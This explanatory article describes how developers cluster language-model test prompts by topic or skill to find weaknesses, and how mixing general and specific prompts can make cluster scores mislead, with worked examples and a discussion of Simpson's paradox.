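# Why grouping prompts by topic can mislead the search for a language model's weaknesses

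## How developers group prompts to find where a model fails

A large language model is a program that produces text in answer to a *prompt*, a written request from a person or another program. Developers test a model on collections of a few hundred to many thousands of prompts and score each answer by comparing it with a known correct one, running it if it is code, or having people or another model grade it. Companies usually report the average score when they announce a model. The average is good enough for ranking models, but it is much less useful to a team deciding which training data to collect next, because the team can't tell from it which kinds of requests the model handles badly.

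Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, note that two models with the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, may fail on quite different problems. They also report that their own model's score on BBH, a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks, fell by almost half after a further round of training. The model often gave the correct answer but then kept writing, because the further training had skipped the end-of-text marker from which a model learns to stop. Judged by the score alone, the drop could be mistaken for damage to the model's reasoning. When the team restored the marker, the score rose from 25.14 to 66.44 with no change to the data. Competition mathematics did require different data, so the team sorted the failures by the operations each problem required and picked training examples to match the weakest combinations. The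 share of problems from the 2026 AIME contest that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from zero to 26.67%.

Reading failures one at a time has the opposite drawback, because a single failure doesn't show whether it belongs to a pattern. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. That might be a slip, or the model may tend to assume that cold cities are northern ones. GPT-5 also got the direction from Ulaanbaatar to Paris wrong, which makes the pattern a little more plausible. Chance makes single failures even harder to interpret. Muse, Briand and colleagues observe in *CASPER* (2026) that a new version of a model can improve overall and still miss items that its predecessor got right.

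Developers therefore work at a level in between, using *slices*. A slice is any subset of the test prompts that share a describable property and that the developer scores together. Muse and colleagues, who test systems that repair software, count a new version as failing when its performance on at least one slice drops below a threshold, such as the previous version's score. Li and colleagues build their slices by labelling each test item with the information it supplies, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the form the answer must take. Labels like these are precise, but somebody has to think of the categories beforehand, and Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) point out in *BEHAVIORBOX* how hard it is to know which categories will matter. Most developers instead derive the groups from the text of the prompts.

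### The procedure on six prompts

Suppose a developer has six test prompts and has scored the model's answers from 0 to 10. The prompts, scores and coordinates here are invented.

| Prompt | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a story | (4, 1) | 9 |
| Write an adventure story | (5, 1) | 8 |
| Write an adventure story about a robot | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Sort a list in Python | (1, 5) | 9 |
| Reverse a string in Python | (1, 4) | 9 |
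| Find the longest word in a list in Python | (2, 5) | 8 |

The middle column holds each *prompt embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate neural network computes from the prompt's text. Prompts with similar meanings get nearby lists. The embeddings here have only two numbers for illustration, but real ones are much longer. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) gives 384 numbers for one common embedding model and 1,536 for another, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) uses 3,072 to sort conversations into topics. A prompt's position relative to other prompts is what matters, since a single number in the list seldom means anything by itself.

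The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity between "Write a story" and "Write an adventure story about a robot" is (4×4 + 1×2) / (√17 × √20), or about 0.98. Between "Write a story" and "Sort a list in Python" it is about 0.43. The maximum is 1, for embeddings that point in the same direction.

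Three methods are common for the next step, grouping the prompts. In K-means, the developer chooses the number of groups in advance. The algorithm assigns each prompt to the group with the nearest average position, recomputes the averages, and repeats until little changes. Ward's method starts with each prompt in its own group and keeps merging the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. This produces a tree that the developer can cut at any level. HDBSCAN finds regions where prompts are densely packed, needs no preset number of groups, and leaves stray prompts out as noise. Distances become uninformative with hundreds of numbers per prompt, so developers often run UMAP before grouping, which reduces the embeddings to a handful of dimensions while keeping close neighbours close.

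K-means set to two groups and Ward's tree cut at two groups both split the six prompts into three story prompts and three Python prompts. Each group is a *topic cluster*, a set of prompts grouped because their embeddings are close, which in practice mostly means they share a subject. The developer then averages the scores in each cluster to get its *cluster score*, which is 7.0 for stories and 8.7 for Python. With a threshold of 7.5, the story cluster counts as a weakness.

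Developers have to judge how low a cluster's average score must be to count as a weakness. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) calls a cluster a weakness when its average is at or below the 25th percentile of scores. This threshold is relative, so even an excellent model has scores that fall at or below it.

Finally, a language model reads some prompts from each cluster and proposes a name, such as "creative writing". The names of the low-scoring clusters make up a *weakness profile*, a plain-language list of the abilities on which the tested model scores low. A data team is likely to act on this list.

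### Current practice

Developers do much of this grouping with ready-made software. The best-known package, BERTopic, embeds the prompts, reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions with UMAP, clusters them with HDBSCAN, and then picks out the words most characteristic of each cluster. *Arena Explorer* (Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2025) applied it to about 52,000 English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The study set a minimum of 20 prompts per cluster, had GPT-4o name each cluster from 20 examples, and computed each model's win rate within each topic. Gemini 1.5 did best on business strategy and noticeably worse on songwriting; Claude 3.5 did well on web development and less well on topics outside technology. For clarity, the study drew the naming examples from prompts of fewer than 100 words. Longer prompts still counted towards the win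 rates, so a cluster named from short prompts could be scored partly on long ones.

The groups also depend on the embedding model. When Tang and colleagues ran two embedding models on a sample of 10,000 prompts, one put the prompts about AI in a large programming category and the other gave them their own category. The researchers left the choice between the two to human preference. That is reasonable for browsing but less so for finding weaknesses, because the score for "programming" then depends partly on which embedding model the analyst picked.

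By 2026 the procedure had moved from test sets to live traffic. Prakash (2026), in *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic*, recommends it for production logs, which record what users asked and what the model replied. In a worked example, Prakash clusters 500 conversations, with equal numbers of harmless ones, toxic ones and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Prakash then ranks the clusters by a risk score that combines the toxicity and attack flags in each, and warns that small changes to UMAP or HDBSCAN settings can alter the clusters dramatically.

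The monitoring company Datadog sells a similar product, *Patterns*. According to its documentation, *Patterns* has a language model summarise each interaction, embeds the summaries, clusters them with UMAP and HDBSCAN, and lists error rates and evaluation results for every topic. By default, it groups interactions by their main goal. A summary written around the main goal probably omits some of the finer conditions in a request, so the embedding model never receives them. Customers can also restrict the analysis to failed interactions to see which topics they come from, but without the successes they can't see the failure rate for each topic, only the number of failures. Bhuiya and colleagues place the research tools Clio and EvalTree in the same family because both cluster texts by their embeddings.

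### Where the idea came from

Grouping inputs to find where a model fails is older than chatbots. Early methods split tables of data by recorded attributes such as nationality, which fails when nobody has recorded the attribute that matters. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which clusters the internal features of an image classifier to find hidden subclasses on which it does badly. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021, published in 2022) searched a model's final layer for regions where errors concentrate. In a classifier of Amazon reviews, the first region it found held reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained only on English, consistently classified as negative. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gave the task its usual name, *slice discovery*, and tested methods in 1,235 settings where the researchers already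 knew a slice on which the model did badly. Its own method was the first to describe slices in words, and it found 36% of the known slices, against at most 23% for earlier methods.

These methods all formed groups using either the internal features or the errors of the model under test. To group prompts, developers usually use embeddings that a separate network computes from the text instead, and they add the model's scores only after forming the groups.

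Sohoni and colleagues argue that if two subclasses look identical in a classifier's own feature space, the classifier must perform equally well on both, because its output depends only on those features. A large gap in accuracy therefore implies that the subclasses are at least partly separable in that space. This argument does not apply to embeddings from another network. Two prompts can have nearly identical embeddings there and still get very different answers from the model under test.

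### Specificity and entailment

The three story prompts in the table have similar subjects but differ in how much they require. Bhuiya and colleagues define a prompt's *specificity* as the number of requirements, stated or implied, that a valid answer must meet. They don't count redundant requirements, so a 1,000-word limit on a story adds nothing if the prompt already limits it to 500.

The prompt "Write a story" requires little more than a story. "Write an adventure story" adds a genre, and "Write an adventure story about a robot" adds a character. A story about a lost explorer satisfies the first two prompts but not the third.

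Sets make this exact. Let V(A) stand for the set of all valid answers to prompt A. Each new requirement removes some answers from the set and puts none in, so

V(adventure story about a robot) ⊂ V(adventure story) ⊂ V(story).

The symbol ⊂ means that the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left and something more. In *prompt entailment*, prompt A entails prompt B when every valid answer to A is also a valid answer to B, so V(A) lies within V(B). A is then at least as specific as B. The robot prompt entails "Write a story", but not the other way around.

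In many pairs of prompts, neither prompt entails the other. "Write an adventure story" and "Write a story about a robot" each add one requirement to "Write a story", but an adventure story doesn't have to include a robot, and a story about a robot doesn't have to be an adventure. Counting requirements would rank the two prompts as equal, while entailment doesn't rank them at all.

Cosine similarity cannot express entailment because it is the same in both directions. "Write a story" and the robot prompt have a similarity of 0.98 in either order, but only one entails the other. To address this, Bhuiya and colleagues replace points with box embeddings, which are regions that can lie inside one another.

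A prompt's specificity is fixed before any model answers it. *Difficulty* is how likely models are to fail a prompt, which a developer can learn only from results. Bhuiya and colleagues expect more specific prompts to be more difficult because they have fewer valid answers. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the definitions.

When a model gives a bad answer, developers see two main possible causes: the model is weak in that area, or the prompt is so specific that the model cannot extrapolate to it from its training data. Sohoni and colleagues earlier drew a similar distinction for image classifiers. Some subclasses are inherently hard, so even the best attainable model makes errors on them. Others suffer because the training data contain too few examples, and a developer who can identify these subclasses can improve performance on them by giving them more weight. The comparison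 is loose, since training on other demanding prompts may well help a model answer a demanding prompt, but in both settings the remedy depends on the cause.

The same is true of the story cluster and its score of 7.0. If the model writes fiction badly, the developer should collect more fiction of every kind. If it writes fiction well but loses track of what the user asked for, more fiction will help little, and the developer should instead collect prompts on any subject that impose several requirements at once. The cluster score is the same either way, so the developer needs another way to find out whether the model is weak in the area or the prompts in it are demanding.

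## The case for grouping by topic or skill

A cluster score is useful only if a model tends to perform about equally well on similar prompts. Otherwise, a topic cluster's score would be no more informative than the score on a random handful of prompts.

Good evidence that they do comes from *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a paper accepted at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Developers usually treat test prompts as independent, so they count 200 prompts as 200 separate pieces of evidence. If many prompts are variations on one another, the result on the first largely predicts the results on the rest, and the developer has less evidence than 200 independent prompts would provide.

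Llewellyn and colleagues embedded the raw prompts of 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks and computed the Hopkins statistic for each. This statistic is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tightly clumped ones. Every value lay between 0.60 and 0.90, so the texts do cluster. To find out whether the results follow the texts, the team built a statistical model in which all prompts in a cluster share one success rate. If the tested language model attempts each prompt m times, the number of successes on prompt i is

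xᵢ ~ Binomial(m, pₖ) for every prompt i in cluster k.

The overall success rate is the plain average of the cluster rates pₖ, so ten near-copies of a prompt count once. The method tries many values for the number of clusters and gives more weight to those that fit the observed results better.

The team applied this to four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security-testing tool, and to two small language models. On held-out prompts, its prediction errors were 4% to 73% lower than those of methods that ignored the clusters. The gain was smallest for instructions hidden inside other text. The clusters also mattered for estimating uncertainty, because treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

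Those factors also give the average cluster size, between 1.3 and 5.6 prompts, so a cluster is far narrower than a topic such as "creative writing". Attack sets contain many variations on a single trick, and the held-out prompts came from the same hand-labelled clusters as the prompts used for fitting. The result therefore strongly supports treating near-paraphrases as a unit, but it supports treating a whole subject that way more weakly. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest, as an extension, letting success rates vary within a cluster.

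### Shared skills instead of shared wording

For broader groups, the better argument is that prompts belong together when they require the same *skill*, meaning something the model has to do to answer them. A question about a loan and a question about a chemical solution are on different subjects, but both may require computing a percentage. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) groups questions this way. GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step solution to each of about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks and, after each step, named the skill it had used, at several levels of detail. All questions that share a skill name form a *skill-slice*, so a question with several steps belongs to several slices. Embeddings were used only to merge near-duplicate names, such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation".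 After merging, 332 slices had at least 100 questions each.

The slices bring out differences that an overall average conceals. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4% of one another. Yet Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. (The second example is as much a subject as a skill, and the line between the two is often blurred in practice.)

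These differences carried over to other questions. Moayeri and colleagues sent each question to whichever of the three models had done best on the relevant skills elsewhere in the collection, and overall accuracy rose by about 3%. They also found that, for all three models, slice accuracies on MMLU Pro, which is text only, had a correlation of at least 0.79 with slice accuracies on benchmarks that include images. Weakness in a skill on one kind of test is thus a fairly good guide to weakness in the same skill on another.

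In their search experiment, the team tried to retrieve 20 questions that required a named skill, and GPT-4o judged how many of the 20 did. Searching by the annotated skills worked far better than searching by embeddings of the question text or image. They suggest that embedding models mostly encode surface features, while the skill often becomes apparent only in the solution. This reason for grouping by skill is also part of the case against clustering raw prompts.

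More recent work still groups prompts by skill but improves the scoring. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used language models to identify the skills in 9,523 test items, then estimated the abilities of 3,811 models with cognitive diagnosis models, which are statistical tools from educational testing that infer what a test-taker has mastered from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The resulting profiles predicted performance on unseen items more accurately than plain averages did. *SCAN* builds a hierarchy of abilities from tags on users' queries. Because fine-grained groups often contain too few prompts to score reliably, it generates extra queries for each tag.

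### How EvalTree builds its groups

A developer who wants a weakness profile still has to choose how fine the groups should be. *QualEval* (Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) uses a flat list. A language model proposes subject domains and sub-tasks for a dataset, shortens the list in several rounds, and rates how relevant each entry is to each test item. Linear programming, an optimisation method, then assigns every item two domains and two sub-tasks, maximising total relevance while keeping each group's size close to how common that domain or sub-task is. QualEval needs no embeddings, and three machine-learning practitioners who checked 100 items found the domains correct 84% of the time and the sub-tasks 90%. But every entry in a flat list has roughly the same level of detail. "Solving equations" may be too broad to act on, and a list fine enough to fix that would be too long to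 read.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the list with a tree that branches from broad skills to narrow ones. It builds the tree in four steps.

1. **Annotation.** GPT-4o mini reads each prompt with a reference answer and writes one phrase for the skill required. The instructions ask for a specific and detailed phrase, but "without including any context or specifics" from the prompt or the answer.
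2. **Embedding.** An embedding model receives only this phrase, never the prompt itself.
3. **Recursive clustering.** K-means divides the phrases into two groups, then separately into three, and so on up to ten. EvalTree keeps the division with the highest silhouette score and repeats the procedure inside each group.
4. **Naming.** Working upwards from the individual prompts, GPT-4o mini summarises the names of each node's children into a name for the node.

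The silhouette score measures how well a division separates the items. For one item, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 if the item sits firmly in its own group and negative if it lies closer to another. The score of a division is the average over all items. If no division of a group has a positive score, EvalTree stops dividing it and attaches the prompts to it directly.

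The tested model's results have played no part up to this point, so one tree can serve any number of models. To extract the weaknesses of a particular one, the developer chooses an accuracy threshold τ, and the algorithm runs a binomial test at every node. The test gives the probability of seeing so few passes if the model's true accuracy on such prompts were exactly τ. For a node with n prompts and k passes, that is

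P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) τⁱ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. A node counts as weak if the probability is below 0.05.

The algorithm starts at the top and extracts a node if it has at least five prompts, it is weak, and every child with 20 or more prompts is also weak. Once it extracts a node, it skips everything below. Otherwise, it moves down to the node's children. The condition on children, or the *child rule*, is meant to prevent labels that are too broad. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model that scores poorly on algebra overall, but only because of abstract algebra. Reporting "algebra" would hide the real weakness.

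### A small tree with numbers

Suppose a developer has 120 prompts, half for stories and half for Python, and marks each answer as a pass or a fail. The threshold τ is 60%. All the figures here are invented.

| Node | Prompts | Passes | Accuracy | Probability of so few passes at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 120 | 75 | 62.5% | 0.74 |
| Writing Python | 60 | 51 | 85% | above 0.99 |
| Writing fiction | 60 | 24 | 40% | 0.001 |
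| Fiction: open-ended stories | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.91 |
| Fiction: stories with many conditions | 30 | 3 | 10% | below 0.001 |

The top node isn't weak, so the algorithm moves down. It finds nothing under Python. "Writing fiction" is clearly weak at 40%, and a flat list of topics would report it. However, one of its two children is a group of 30 open-ended stories on which the model does well, so the child rule stops the algorithm from extracting it. The algorithm goes down another level and extracts "stories with many conditions". If this node splits further into two groups of 15, the child rule ignores them because both are below the minimum of 20. The weakness profile then has one entry, which is correct.

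An algorithm that runs so many tests will flag some nodes by chance. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this and leave it to the developer to account for it when choosing τ.

### Evidence for EvalTree

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the tree shows that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

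Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with their own implementation of QualEval and with an adaptation of TextDiff, a method for describing how two collections of text differ. In their version of TextDiff, GPT-4o reads 50 prompts that the evaluated model failed and 50 that it passed, then proposes 20 possible weaknesses. A second model finds all the prompts that test each proposed weakness, and the method keeps the proposals on which the evaluated model scores lowest. Asking a model to guess from examples can produce entries that aren't weaknesses. TextDiff's list of ten weaknesses for Llama 3.1 8B included matrices and determinants, but the model solved 60% of the held-out problems on that subject, above its overall 48.7%.

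It's hard to score a weakness profile for a real model, since nobody knows the complete list of its weaknesses. The researchers therefore planted some. They wrote down ten skills for MATH and generated artificial results for an imaginary model that was bad at exactly those. The chance of a correct answer was

P(correct) = 0.7 × dᵐ,

where m is the number of planted weaknesses that the problem tests. With d = 0.2, the imaginary model solves 70% of problems that involve no planted weakness, 14% of those that involve one, and 2.8% of those that involve two. The team then checked how far the problems covered by each method's profile overlapped with those covered by the planted list.

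| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision is the share of problems under the reported weaknesses that belong to a planted weakness, and recall is the share of the planted problems that the profile covers. F1 combines the two. The figures are for ten-entry profiles. QualEval and TextDiff covered nearly everything because their entries were broad. One of the planted weaknesses was solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions. EvalTree named the formulas, while the other two methods reported polynomials and their roots in general.

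This is good evidence that a tree locates narrow skills better than a flat list does. The test did not cover specificity, because every planted weakness was a skill or subject. The imaginary model never failed a prompt for having too many requirements, so the test did not penalize methods that couldn't detect such failures.

A profile also has to help improve the model. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 128 training problems aimed at the nine weaknesses EvalTree identified in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on these problems raised the model's accuracy on held-out MATH problems from 48.7% to 52.4%, averaged over five runs. The gain was about 2.5 times that from the same number of problems written from a generic description of mathematical reasoning, and it was also larger than the gain from problems guided by TextDiff or QualEval. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science code, the same approach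 raised a different model's score from 29.2% to 36.9%.

The names may not explain all of the improvement. For every new problem, GPT-4o mini also received five examples, which came from the weak node in the EvalTree condition and from the whole benchmark in the generic condition. These examples contained all the detail that the annotations leave out. The experiment shows that a weak node is a good source of guidance, but it doesn't separate the effect of the node's name from that of its contents. A developer who passes only the name to a data team may see a smaller improvement.

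The tree's shape seems to matter less on MATH than on code. When the team built the tree by merging similar phrases from the bottom up instead of dividing them from the top down, accuracy on MATH rose slightly to 52.9%, but accuracy on DS-1000 fell to 33.4%.

EvalTree also costs less to run than TextDiff and QualEval. For 20 weaknesses on MATH, the cost of running language models was about 20 times higher with TextDiff and 8 times higher with QualEval. TextDiff checks every prompt against every proposed weakness, and QualEval rates every prompt against every entry in its list and writes a reason for each rating. EvalTree annotates each prompt once, however many weaknesses it reports.

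### Names that lead to a cause

Another advantage is that people can read these groups. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to votes from Chatbot Arena and found a node on ethical and inclusive communication where small models such as Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. When they read the prompts, they found many toxic requests. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the prompts in the node, against 4.7% in the whole dataset. When one answer in a pair was toxic and the other wasn't, voters at this node chose the toxic one 86.8% of the time. GPT-4 had lost votes for refusing, so its low score was real but came from how people voted. A developer could discover this only because the group had a recognisable theme and prompts that someone could inspect.

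*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) also uses readable groups, in this case to study how people use Anthropic's Claude. For each conversation, a language model answers a question such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Clio embeds these answers, groups them with K-means, and has a model name the groups and arrange them in a hierarchy. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysts at Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. Clio is meant to describe usage rather than score a model, and its accuracy shows that the groups match topics but doesn't show that the conversations in a group are equally hard.

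*SkillVerse* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) groups tasks drawn from critiques of a model's answers. A language model reviews each answer, with help from programs that check things like word counts, and SkillVerse splits the review into short judgements of the form "model, succeeded or failed, task". It embeds only the task, so successes and failures at the same task can land in the same group. It then merges similar tasks from the bottom up into a tree. To check the groups, the team asked people to rate how similar pairs of tasks were. After the team excluded pairs with middling ratings, the clustering put 91.6% of the similar pairs together and kept 88.3% of the dissimilar ones apart.

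The resulting profile helped predict weaknesses that nobody had tested. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4o the profile of Gemini 1.5 Flash and asked it to propose new tasks on which that model would struggle. Gemini's success rate on these tasks was 55%, compared with 77% on tasks that GPT-4o proposed without any performance data. The tasks based on the profile included choosing words according to logical rules, where Gemini succeeded 14.8% of the time, and avoiding particular sounds, where it succeeded 27.1% of the time. Without the profile, GPT-4o expected Gemini to have trouble writing a story that breaks the laws of physics, but Gemini succeeded every time.

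### When the child rule does not help

In the small tree above, the child rule solved the problem of a broad, easy prompt sharing a group with a narrow, demanding one. It worked because the children happened to separate the open-ended stories from the demanding ones, but the algorithm has no way to ensure such a split.

Suppose the clustering instead divides the same 60 story prompts, with the same 24 passes, by genre. The 30 adventure stories and 30 mysteries each include 15 open-ended prompts and 15 demanding ones, and the model passes 12 in each genre. If its true accuracy in a genre were 60%, the probability of 12 or fewer passes would be 0.02, so both children are weak. This satisfies the child rule, and EvalTree reports "writing fiction". The model's results are the same, but a data team using this profile would now collect more fiction of every kind. Even if the next level down separated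 open-ended from demanding prompts, the algorithm would never reach it, because it skips everything below a node it has extracted.

Which of the two divisions occurs depends on the annotations, the clustering's only input. A phrase such as "crafting an engaging adventure narrative" would fit both a one-line request for an adventure story and a request with six conditions. The instruction to omit specifics makes such phrases more likely. The instruction is useful because without it the clusters might form around robots or trains instead of skills, but a prompt's requirements are often among those specifics.

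EvalTree's instructions also ask for detail, so an annotator might well write "composing a story that satisfies several constraints". The problem is probably smaller in mathematics, because harder problems tend to require different techniques and the annotation names the technique. The risk is greatest for open-ended requests, where the same skill can come with one condition or ten.

SkillVerse partly addresses this. It draws its judgements from reviews of the answers, so a single requirement can form its own group. Tian and colleagues found groups for meeting a word count, including or excluding given phrases, and following a set format. Larger models in a family sometimes did worse on these than smaller ones. A data team would learn much more from such entries than from "writing fiction". However, each judgement covers just one task, so a request with five conditions becomes five judgements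 in up to five groups. The success rate for "meeting a word count" then combines prompts that asked for nothing else with prompts that asked for four other things. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their routing experiment, which scores skills separately and does not account for the extra difficulty of using several together.

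## How an average over a topic hides specificity

Bhuiya and colleagues argue that topic clusters mislead developers, and they illustrate the problem with four requests:

- a story of around 500 words about a romantic adventure of a robot and a person
- a short story about a robot's adventure
- a short adventure story
- a romantic story

The robot romance is the most specific of the four prompts and entails the other three. In the example, the model does well on the plain romantic story but worse on both robot prompts.

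An embedding model places a prompt for a robot romance close to one for a plain romance, so the two end up in the same cluster. The model being tested fails at the robot romance, which lowers the cluster's score, and the developer flags the cluster as a weakness. Because the cluster as a whole is about romantic stories, the developer adds "writing romantic stories" to the weakness profile. The data team then collects more romances, even though the model could already write plain ones.

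An open request for a romantic story lets the model write whichever kind of romance it writes best, so a high score shows only that it can write some good romance. Bhuiya and colleagues go a bit too far when they take the good romantic story as proof that the model is competent at romance in general. But even the weaker conclusion makes "romantic stories" a poor description of the failure.

Bhuiya and colleagues think the correct entry is robot adventure stories, since the model does poorly on both of those prompts. Four prompts are too few to tell whether the robot or the number of requirements causes the failures. A developer could test this by asking for a 500-word romance between two rival bakers on a sinking ferry. If the model fails that too, robots are probably not the problem. The example also doesn't show how often developers are misled. The researchers thought having experts judge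 the clusters would be too costly, so they relied on proxy measures.

### A false alarm

The same thing can happen in any cluster that mixes *general* prompts, which have few requirements, with *specific* prompts, which have many. If g is the share of general prompts, then

cluster score = g × (pass rate on general prompts) + (1 − g) × (pass rate on specific prompts).

The two pass rates depend on the model, while g depends on which prompts happen to be in the test set.

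Suppose a model passes 90% of general prompts and 40% of specific ones, whatever the topic. (The numbers in this example and the next two are invented.) The developer has 100 prompts on each of two topics and flags any topic that scores below 75%.

| Topic | General prompts | Specific prompts | Passes | Cluster score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 20 | 80 | 18 + 32 | 50% |
| Poetry | 80 | 20 | 72 + 8 | 80% |

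The developer flags travel planning but not poetry, even though topic has no effect on this model. The gap between the two scores is the difference in the share of general prompts times the difference in pass rates between general and specific prompts, or 0.6 × 50 = 30 percentage points.

A significance test like the one in EvalTree would not prevent the mistake of blaming the topic here. If the model's true pass rate on these travel prompts were 75%, the probability of 50 or fewer passes would be below one in a million. The test would correctly show that the score is low, and more prompts in the same proportions would only strengthen that evidence.

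### A hidden weakness

Mixing general and specific prompts can also hide a weakness. Suppose a cluster of recipe requests has 90 general prompts and 10 specific ones, and the model passes 81 of the general prompts but only 1 of the specific ones. The cluster still scores 82%, which is above the 75% threshold.

Even if the model failed all ten specific prompts, the cluster would still score 81%, so no result on those prompts could get it flagged. At these pass rates, specific prompts would have to make up about 19% of the cluster before its score fell below 75%.

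Bhuiya and colleagues describe this effect as diluting a weakness. They found a possible case when they mapped the same prompts for two models, Llama 2 7B and the larger Llama 2 70B. The larger model did better across much of the map, but the regions where it mostly did well also contained small, scattered failures on very specific prompts. The smaller model had some of the same failures. A cluster covering such a region could easily have a good average despite these failures.

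Researchers in medical imaging call this problem *hidden stratification*, meaning that a category contains unlabelled subsets and a model does much worse on some of them. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with the condition above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled the images for drains and found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

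About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so these cases dominated the overall figure. They also mattered least, because those patients were already receiving treatment, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

The team then tried to find such subsets automatically by running K-means on the classifier's internal features. For collapsed lungs, this worked fairly well: drains appeared in 17% of the cases in a cluster with many errors and in 84% of those in a cluster with few. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate the known subsets. Clustering can therefore expose a hidden subset, but only if the features it uses distinguish that subset from the rest. For prompts, whether it can find differences in specificity depends on how much information about specificity the embeddings contain.

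### A reversal between two models

Suppose a company offers two travel-planning models. Model X serves travel agencies, which send detailed briefs, and model Y serves a public website, where most requests are short. X passes 95% of general prompts and 50% of specific ones, while Y passes 90% and 40%. The company takes 100 prompts from each model's logs.

| Model | Passes on general prompts | Passes on specific prompts | Overall |
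|---|---|---|---|
| X | 19 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 59% |
| Y | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |

X is better at both kinds of request, but its overall score is 21 points lower. A company that compared only overall scores would replace the better model with the worse one.

This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses when the population is divided into groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), a reversal cannot occur if the groups make up the same share of both sides of the comparison. If X and Y answered the same test prompts, X would come out ahead. The danger is therefore greatest with production logs, or when a team tests each new version on a fresh sample of requests.

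The false alarm about travel planning is a related case. Topic makes no difference to the score among general prompts or among specific ones, but topic and score are associated when all the prompts are pooled. The encyclopedia's example is that people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with a headache, but the association disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

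Full reversals are probably uncommon. The encyclopedia cites simulations that found a probability of no more than 3% in randomly generated data. That figure is a poor guide to how common false alarms are, because they can occur without a reversal if the mix of prompts differs between topics.

A recent reversal comes from AI coding agents, which write code and submit it to software projects as *pull requests*, or proposed changes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, analysed 33,596 pull requests from five agents. For four of the five, projects accepted a higher share of the requests that listed a co-author, normally a human, than of those that didn't. But when all five agents were combined, projects accepted only 53.8% of the co-authored requests, compared with 79.8% of the others. This happened because one agent, Codex, supplied 65% of the data, had a high acceptance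 rate and rarely listed a co-author.

Dividing the data by agent was not enough either. For the agent Devin, co-authored requests had an advantage of 33.5 points, but this shrank to 1.6 when Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same project. For GitHub Copilot, an advantage of 41.2 points fell to 4.8 when they also left out requests with only one commit, many of which were unfinished drafts. Only 38 Copilot requests without a co-author remained in that comparison, so a moderate effect is still possible. A developer who divides prompts by specificity could have the same problem, because specific prompts may also be longer, or graders may mark them more strictly, and either could account for part of a gap that looks like an effect of specificity.

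### Scoring each level separately

The simplest remedy is to score general and specific prompts separately within each topic, and then combine the scores using the same mix for every topic:

adjusted score = m × (topic's pass rate on general prompts) + (1 − m) × (topic's pass rate on specific prompts),

where m is the share of general prompts in the common mix. Travel planning and poetry together have 100 general and 100 specific prompts, so m = 0.5 is a natural choice. Both topics then score 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65%, and the false alarm disappears. With the same mix, model X scores 72.5% and model Y 65%, which puts them in the right order.

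For the recipes, the separate scores of 90% and 10% are more useful than any combined score. With a common mix of 90% general prompts, the adjusted score would again be 82%, which would hide the weakness.

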